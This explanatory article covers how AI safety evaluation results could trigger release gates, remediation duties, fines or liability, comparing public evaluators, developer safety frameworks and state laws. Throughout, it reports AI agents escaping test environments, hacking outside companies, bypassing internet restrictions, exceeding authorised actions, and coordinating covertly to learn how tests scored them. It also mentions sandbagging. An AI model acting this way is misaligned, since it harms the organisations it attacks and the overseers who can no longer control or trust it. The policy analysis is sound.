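# Attaching consequences to AI safety evaluation results: release gates, remediation duties and liability

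## How a test result can lead to a decision

AI safety evaluations are structured tests that companies and government institutes run to learn what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards against misuse work. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier developers, test their own models before release, and a few public bodies also test many of these models. In most places, the law attaches no consequences to the results, so a developer may release a model even if a test shows that it gives real help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon. Developers sometimes repair a model or hold it back after a bad result, but mostly by choice or because they had promised to.

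### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) used a simple one in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They gave four models questions from a chemistry dataset called WMDP-Chem and counted the correct answers. The questions test potentially dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough not to trigger the models' safety filters. Other capability tests take far more work. In a 2024 review of its first year, Britain's AI Safety Institute described three methods: automated sets of hundreds of questions, sessions in which experts on a threat probe the model by hand, and "human uplift" studies, which are close to randomised trials and measure whether a novice does better at a harmful task with the model's help.

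A safeguard evaluation tests whether the measures against misuse work. Bowen and colleagues rewrote the same chemistry questions as requests a would-be attacker might type, and counted how often each model complied. The compliance score shows how easily a stranger can get at the knowledge that the accuracy score measures.

Some newer tests measure both at once. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, covers ambiguous requests, where the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored around 67%. Even when a model flagged a question as potentially dual-use, it usually went on to answer.

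Tests of behaviour are different again, because the tester gives the model an ordinary, harmless job and watches how it does it. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher of agent evaluations, gave the example of an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps without human prompting) booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight. A tester who reads through every step may find that the agent made a huge mistake along the way, say by using a payment card without permission. Kapoor added that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act, even in cases this simple.

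That gap drew wide attention in 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### The public evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is one of three public bodies that often come up in this debate. It is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests commercial models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that it can measure the models' underlying capabilities. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence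 (CAISSI). Its budget is about $10 million a year.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and now part of the Cabinet Office, does similar work with much more money. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with the EU's AI Act and is the only one of the three with a law to enforce. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

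### The chain from test to consequence

A test result can force action only if six conditions are met. Someone must run the test. The test must produce a finding that reaches whoever needs it. A threshold, fixed in advance, must mark the level of capability or risk at which a stated action is due. A person or body must have the authority to decide that the model has reached that threshold. The decision must have a consequence. Finally, someone must check that the developer carried it out.

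Bowen and colleagues' chemistry exercise shows the first half of this chain. They set two thresholds, 60% for accuracy on the chemistry questions and 20% for compliance with dangerous requests, and used them to determine what each model would need. The method still applies, although the models are long out of date.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | What the thresholds would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
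| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Stronger safeguards needed |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% | Fit for controlled access, if the model's files stay secure |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% | Lower risk, perhaps fit for wider access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% | Lower risk, perhaps fit for wider access |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge of chemistry, so a capability test alone would have put them in the same category. Only the safeguard test separated them. But the exercise ends once the results are compared with the threshold. Bowen and colleagues picked the two numbers arbitrarily, as an illustration, and had no authority over OpenAI, so their finding about GPT-4o was advice.

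The same thing happens to official tests, and there are recent cases for every link.

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model for testing. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, so its extent is uncertain, but nothing in British law would have prevented one.

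A finding can also lead to no decision. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens is itself dangerous, and AISI also withholds sensitive results. A developer may well fix a problem it learns of privately, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

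A US executive order of 2026, EO 14409, sets up a benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot see where the threshold lies, and the Director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement leaves no outside expert in a position to catch an error. The consequence of meeting the threshold is light. The government asks participating developers to give it access to the model for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it, and a developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order.

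The British arrangement lacks authority. AISI is not a regulator, and the decision to release stays with the developer, as techUK (2024) noted early on. In 2024 AISI wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and mentioned the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing. Two years later it still had no power to compel developers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the accompanying announcement contained "no obligation on AI developers".

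*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government body needs if it is to receive safety findings: enough security to protect the information, enough technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and the independence to respond impartially. AISI has the competence but lacks the authority. CAISI has a small budget and no legal authority over developers. Its independence is also now in doubt, because former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The AI Office has the authority, but it is unclear whether it has the competence and speed.

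Test results under CAISI's agreements bind no one, and NIST accurately describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". Voluntary testing still does some good. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and developers have their own reasons to fix them. But a voluntary system has no way to require a fix when it is expensive and the developer would rather release the model without it.

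The last step, checking that companies comply, is the easiest to forget. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump, who asked them for "tremendous self-policing"; two months later his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Even a legal duty is hard to check. Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in Lisbon in November that the European Commission had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents have been doing.

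### From publication to damages

The consequences on offer run from mild to severe, roughly in this order:

1. Publication. The result becomes public, and customers, investors and journalists draw their own conclusions.
2. A duty to explain. The developer must answer an authority's questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their escaped agents.
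3. A duty to fix, or remediation duty. The developer must repair the problem by a deadline and show that the repair works.
4. Restricted access. The model stays in use, but only for some customers or with some functions switched off.
5. Delayed release. The model waits until it passes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of six weeks in the next stage of developing its latest model on 30 November 2026, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported. No authority had ordered it.
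6. Withdrawal. A model already in use comes off the market. Several bills in the US Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but in the survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, from November 2026, none had become law.
7. A fine, which goes to the state.
8. Damages, which a court orders the developer to pay to the people harmed.

This order is only rough, because a long delay in a fast-moving market can cost a developer more than a modest fine, and publication can hurt more than either if a large customer leaves because of it.

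### Before harm or after it, and for what

Delay and restriction can come before anyone has suffered harm. Such decisions use laboratory test results to predict what the model would probably do in the world. If the prediction is wrong, the public needlessly loses a useful product. Courts award damages after harm has occurred, when the dispute is about who caused it. This gives a judge firmer evidence, but damages come too late if the harm is an epidemic. Fines can come before or after harm, since a regulator may fine a company for skipping a test even if the test would have found nothing.

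Whether the EU's AI Act applies to models still in testing is not yet settled. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, even an alarming test result triggers nothing under the Act if the behaviour stays inside the laboratory.

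The effect of a penalty also depends on what it punishes. Suppose a developer's own test shows that its model can plan a chemical attack. If the law fines the developer for that result, a rival that never ran the test pays nothing, so the fine on its own rewards weak testing. Fining developers that skip the test removes that advantage, and fining those that misreport the result discourages false reports, but neither fine requires a developer to act on a bad result. The law could combine these approaches by making a bad result trigger a duty to fix the problem, and penalising only developers that ignore the duty, skip the test or lie about the result.

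The EU's rules tend to regulate how companies assess and manage risk rather than how their models score on tests. Virkkunen said that providers of very capable models must have outside experts test them and must monitor the models once they are on the market. The German news item *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, from December 2026, relays a report that the Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The possible charge is inadequate risk assessment in internal research. The Commission's spokesman confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was reviewing the answers.

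### The main views

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much of the process from test result to decision the law should prescribe. Some would leave the decision to developers, who know their models best and have written safety frameworks that tie thresholds to actions. Several American states have begun to require developers to publish such commitments and to impose audits or penalties on those who break them. Others want a public authority to approve each frontier model before release, much as aviation regulators inspect a new aircraft. Another proposal would let developers release models without permission but give an authority the power to restrict or withdraw a model if evidence against it emerges. Advocates of liability would have the courts make developers pay for harm that their own tests had indicated was a risk. Some think no test result should be binding yet.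 They argue that institutes in different countries use different tests and so cannot declare a model safe or unsafe, a reason reported in Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute*.

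## Developers decide under their own frameworks

People who would leave the decision with developers argue first that developers hold the evidence. A developer has every version of its model, including versions without safeguards, and the records of its training and tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in July 2026 that its staff had reviewed 141,000 past evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. To do the same review, an outsider would have had to learn that those records existed and then persuade Anthropic to hand them over.

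Developers can also act quickly on test results, probably faster than a government agency could. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

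Developers can also revise their own frameworks as the science changes. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it originally had in mind, did not require them, and it made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts more testing. If a legislature had written the 2023 threshold into a statute, it might still be in force. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years.

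Anthropic's chief executive also argues that good practice spreads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in it. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but the frameworks did spread, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the later laws in California, New York and the EU.

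### From fixed promises to arguments

Policy researchers call the original idea an if-then commitment: the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to stop if it can't. As GovAI describes Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised the host governments that they would publish such frameworks, and that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves.

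An if-then promise needs a test to show when it applies and a list of the safeguards it then requires. Anthropic has since loosened both. In October 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a numerical safety margin, because nobody could yet predict with confidence how much more capable a somewhat larger model would be. In February 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models would need, which it had found "overly rigid", and instead asked for a "strong argument" that the risk was contained.

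There are good scientific reasons for these changes, since fixed tests become outdated and a fixed list can require the wrong control. But the changes also make it harder to hold Anthropic to its word. An outsider could in principle check whether Anthropic had run a named test and installed a named control, but whether an argument is strong depends on who is judging.

A company that sets its own rules can revise them just before the rules take effect. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic explained that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to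 approve the change.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It also lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

### How a result becomes a decision at Anthropic

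Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical or biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.
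- **Sabotage.** People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly do something that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

Anthropic explains what doubling means. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows ninefold. At double speed, two such years fit into one, so it grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

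Anthropic lists two sets of measures for each threshold, those it plans to take whatever its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. The two sets are similar for known weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards). The sets differ more for new weapons. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security at about the fourth level of a five-level scale devised by the research institute RAND, enough to hold off well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, and states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

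When a model crosses a threshold, the result is mostly a written analysis. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

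Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. Under the policy, at least 200 employees also see the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, a third party examines whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

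Tests often fail to settle whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had earlier promised to do for models of that strength. The doubt counted against the model, as it would under a cautious rule, but the only consequence was a report, and the model had already been released.

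Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research in July 2026. The threshold no longer counts as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic published the change and explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a level pace would not indicate. But the change also affects when Anthropic's own obligations apply, because the same threshold determines when it may need an outside review and when most of its promises about competitors take effect.

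Beyond the thresholds, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress against them. Such public goals can lead to safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

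### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to the old if-then form. It covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. In 2025 it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development of such a model until it had.

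OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Soon after OpenAI published the framework, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The post also described the Critical threshold for cyber as extremely high, but sixteen months later OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it.

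OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for a capability only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. Other capabilities go on a research list. The Decoder reported in 2025 that this list included autonomous replication, sandbagging (a model underperforming on a test to hide an ability) and bypassing safety mechanisms. OpenAI had reason to leave them there, since a threshold is of little use without a test. But the framework had no threshold for an agent that gets around its restrictions, which is close to what went wrong in 2026.

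Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", which in the September 2025 version of its framework cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before outside release. For models that could speed up AI research, the same review also applies to large-scale internal deployment.

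All three companies therefore make the judgement and sign off on it themselves. OpenAI's rules give the most detail on what happens at a given level, while Anthropic's are the most specific about who must read the reasoning.

### If a competitor goes ahead

Each company has also left itself room to relax its safeguards in response to what other developers do. OpenAI's clause drew the most attention. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after the rewrite it would consider releasing even a model that posed a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the real-world risk had changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote more generally in 2025 that its adoption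 of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The one exception, in a footnote, was that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It argued that the public faces the combined risk from all developers, and that if one stops while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

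Three narrower promises took its place:

1. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.
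3. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless. The industry is in a close race now. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, relays Amodei's own estimate that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic must still follow a stricter procedure if the behaviour of others plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and the report must describe how Anthropic compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public.

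In June 2026 Anthropic extended the argument to pauses in general. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop, each able to verify that the others had done so. It also noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

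This is a reasonable claim about total risk, provided that the rivals would carry on and their models would be about as dangerous. But any developer can make the same argument at almost any time, and a developer that relies on it gives the others a reason to do the same. How much a developer loses by pausing alone is also partly an empirical question, and some evidence emerged in 2026.

### Why developers stopped in 2026

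The Hugging Face breach began in July 2026 as a test of OpenAI agents' cyber skills. The agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its system was responsible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, later reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them.

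A release gate could not have prevented this, because the model was still in the laboratory and the harm came from the testing itself. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run until late August. It also moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown: the breach, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI was therefore responding to both an outside event and a predefined threshold, and the public account does not show whether either alone would have led it to slow down.

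Astra is the best evidence that a company-held gate can work. OpenAI had written down the threshold more than a year earlier. When its own test results came close enough to that threshold to raise doubt, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it formally placed the model at the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refused advanced cyber requests. A predefined rule started this process, but OpenAI used its own discretion to decide that the new safeguards were good enough, less than four weeks after its first announcement.

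In late September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The 2025 framework has no threshold for that, so halting the release was at OpenAI's discretion, which shows that discretion can be stricter than the rule. The decision also depended on managers who were willing to listen to the researchers, at a time when regulators and the press were watching the company closely.

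By then OpenAI had stopped more than one release. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report from around the end of November, links the pause to a series of security failures. In one, an agent in a training task bypassed its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and users' images leaked. In another, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. According to the report, it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

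Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. The pause covered the riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Anthropic also suspended its outside cyber evaluations.

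In August, during a cyber test run by the security company Irregular, a configuration error gave Meta's Muse model access to the internet, and the model hacked another company. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He described the delay as discretionary and argued that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

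Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, the clearest case of a company acting without a rule or an incident to force it. It had raised its own standard for starting the next round of training, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Mathur, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. None of the three promises about competitors required these steps.

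*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the decision. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged the pause, and Amodei himself wrote of "costly delays". Still, two leading developers stopped some of their most advanced work for weeks at a time, with no agreement between them, and neither stopped competing. That weakens the claim that a single company cannot pause alone and remain competitive, though the result might be different for a pause that lasted a year or began while every rival was speeding up.

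### What pauses do not cover

Developers have also used their own discretion over whether and when to publish safety reports. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document the following month. No outside event forced any of these choices.

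It is harder for outsiders to see how much time a developer spends on testing. In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts can be true, because automated tests can run a large set of questions overnight, but experts who probe a model by hand still need time, and a release date set in advance limits how much they get.

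Google's reporting in 2026 showed a similar weakness. In May its Gemini model broke into three companies during a cyber test, one by guessing passwords and two by using credentials it had found in a public repository. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, KTVU reports. Until then, Google had the facts for its own decisions, but people outside the company did not.

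In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pact with President Trump dated 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to strengthen their internal controls, bring in outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for this work. Amodei says that Anthropic had already agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's, and that the Accord called for similar steps. The pact has no legal force. It may lead to more people seeing a bad evaluation result, but the company still decides how to respond.

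Both leading companies now argue that they need common rules. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each successive level of capability, so that the more careful ones would not fall behind. The proposal included no means of enforcement. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. Webtekno reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains models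 make by reasoning step by step.

Amodei went further and asked for legislation, including a limit on using new models to build their successors. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could work on the next one. Nolan reported that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The difference suggests that a company will accept a much longer wait when its rivals have to accept it too.

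Some state and European rules already apply, and the companies have written separate documents to address them. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for California alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the companies' risk reports for revealing things that are alarming or embarrassing to them. But he thinks a developer could game such a report, and he takes Anthropic's two documents as a sign that a company will write one version for the law and another "for real".

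## Publish, audit and penalise broken commitments

When developers first wrote their safety frameworks, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California changed that in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The largest developers must now publish their frameworks, follow them and report their test results, and the state can fine them if they don't. Developers still choose their own thresholds and tests, and no test score bars a model from release.

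Supporters call this "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) argue that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. A law that makes developers disclose what they find gives later legislators better evidence. It also lets the companies, which hold much of the technical knowledge, design safety practices while public bodies check their claims. They do not claim that SB 53 is enough, and they want California to build up its capacity for evaluation. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives developers' reports.

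*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

This approach also relies less on the tests than a pass mark would, because a state can enforce a promise without first deciding which test counts and what score is too dangerous. It needs only the published document and a record of what the company did. If a developer finished its evaluations a few days late, as Anthropic once did, and the deadline was in the framework it had published under SB 53, California could seek a penalty without showing that the delay made anyone less safe.

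Six measures now follow this approach or build on it:

| Measure | Status | What it sets up |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025; in force | Published frameworks, summaries of test results, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports |
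| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | State recognition of expert outside assessors |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted 9 September 2026; registry due by 1 January 2029 | A register of AI auditors, with rules on independence |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; not law | Yearly audits, plus assessments of adequacy for the biggest developers |

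### What the states can punish

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Smaller ones have some duties too, but only the large ones face the law's civil penalties. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation if it does any of four things:

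1. It fails to publish, or to send to the state, a document that the law requires.
2. It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.
3. It fails to report a critical safety incident.
4. It fails to follow its own framework.

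Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control.

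SB 53 does not list a bad test result as a violation. If a developer finds that its model gives expert help with a chemical weapon, it can still release the model as long as it publishes a summary of the result and its own framework allows the release.

The law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it sets thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards in light of the results, and uses outside assessors. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews this work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. By the day of release, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

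The rules are looser for models that stay inside the company. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries, and a California Legislature analysis lists this secrecy among the late changes to the bill. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

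That narrowing could matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's agents physically hurt anyone. The breach might qualify under another heading, for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but OpenAI could dispute nearly every part of that definition.

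New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53, including the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. However, the final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add its own reporting and publication requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

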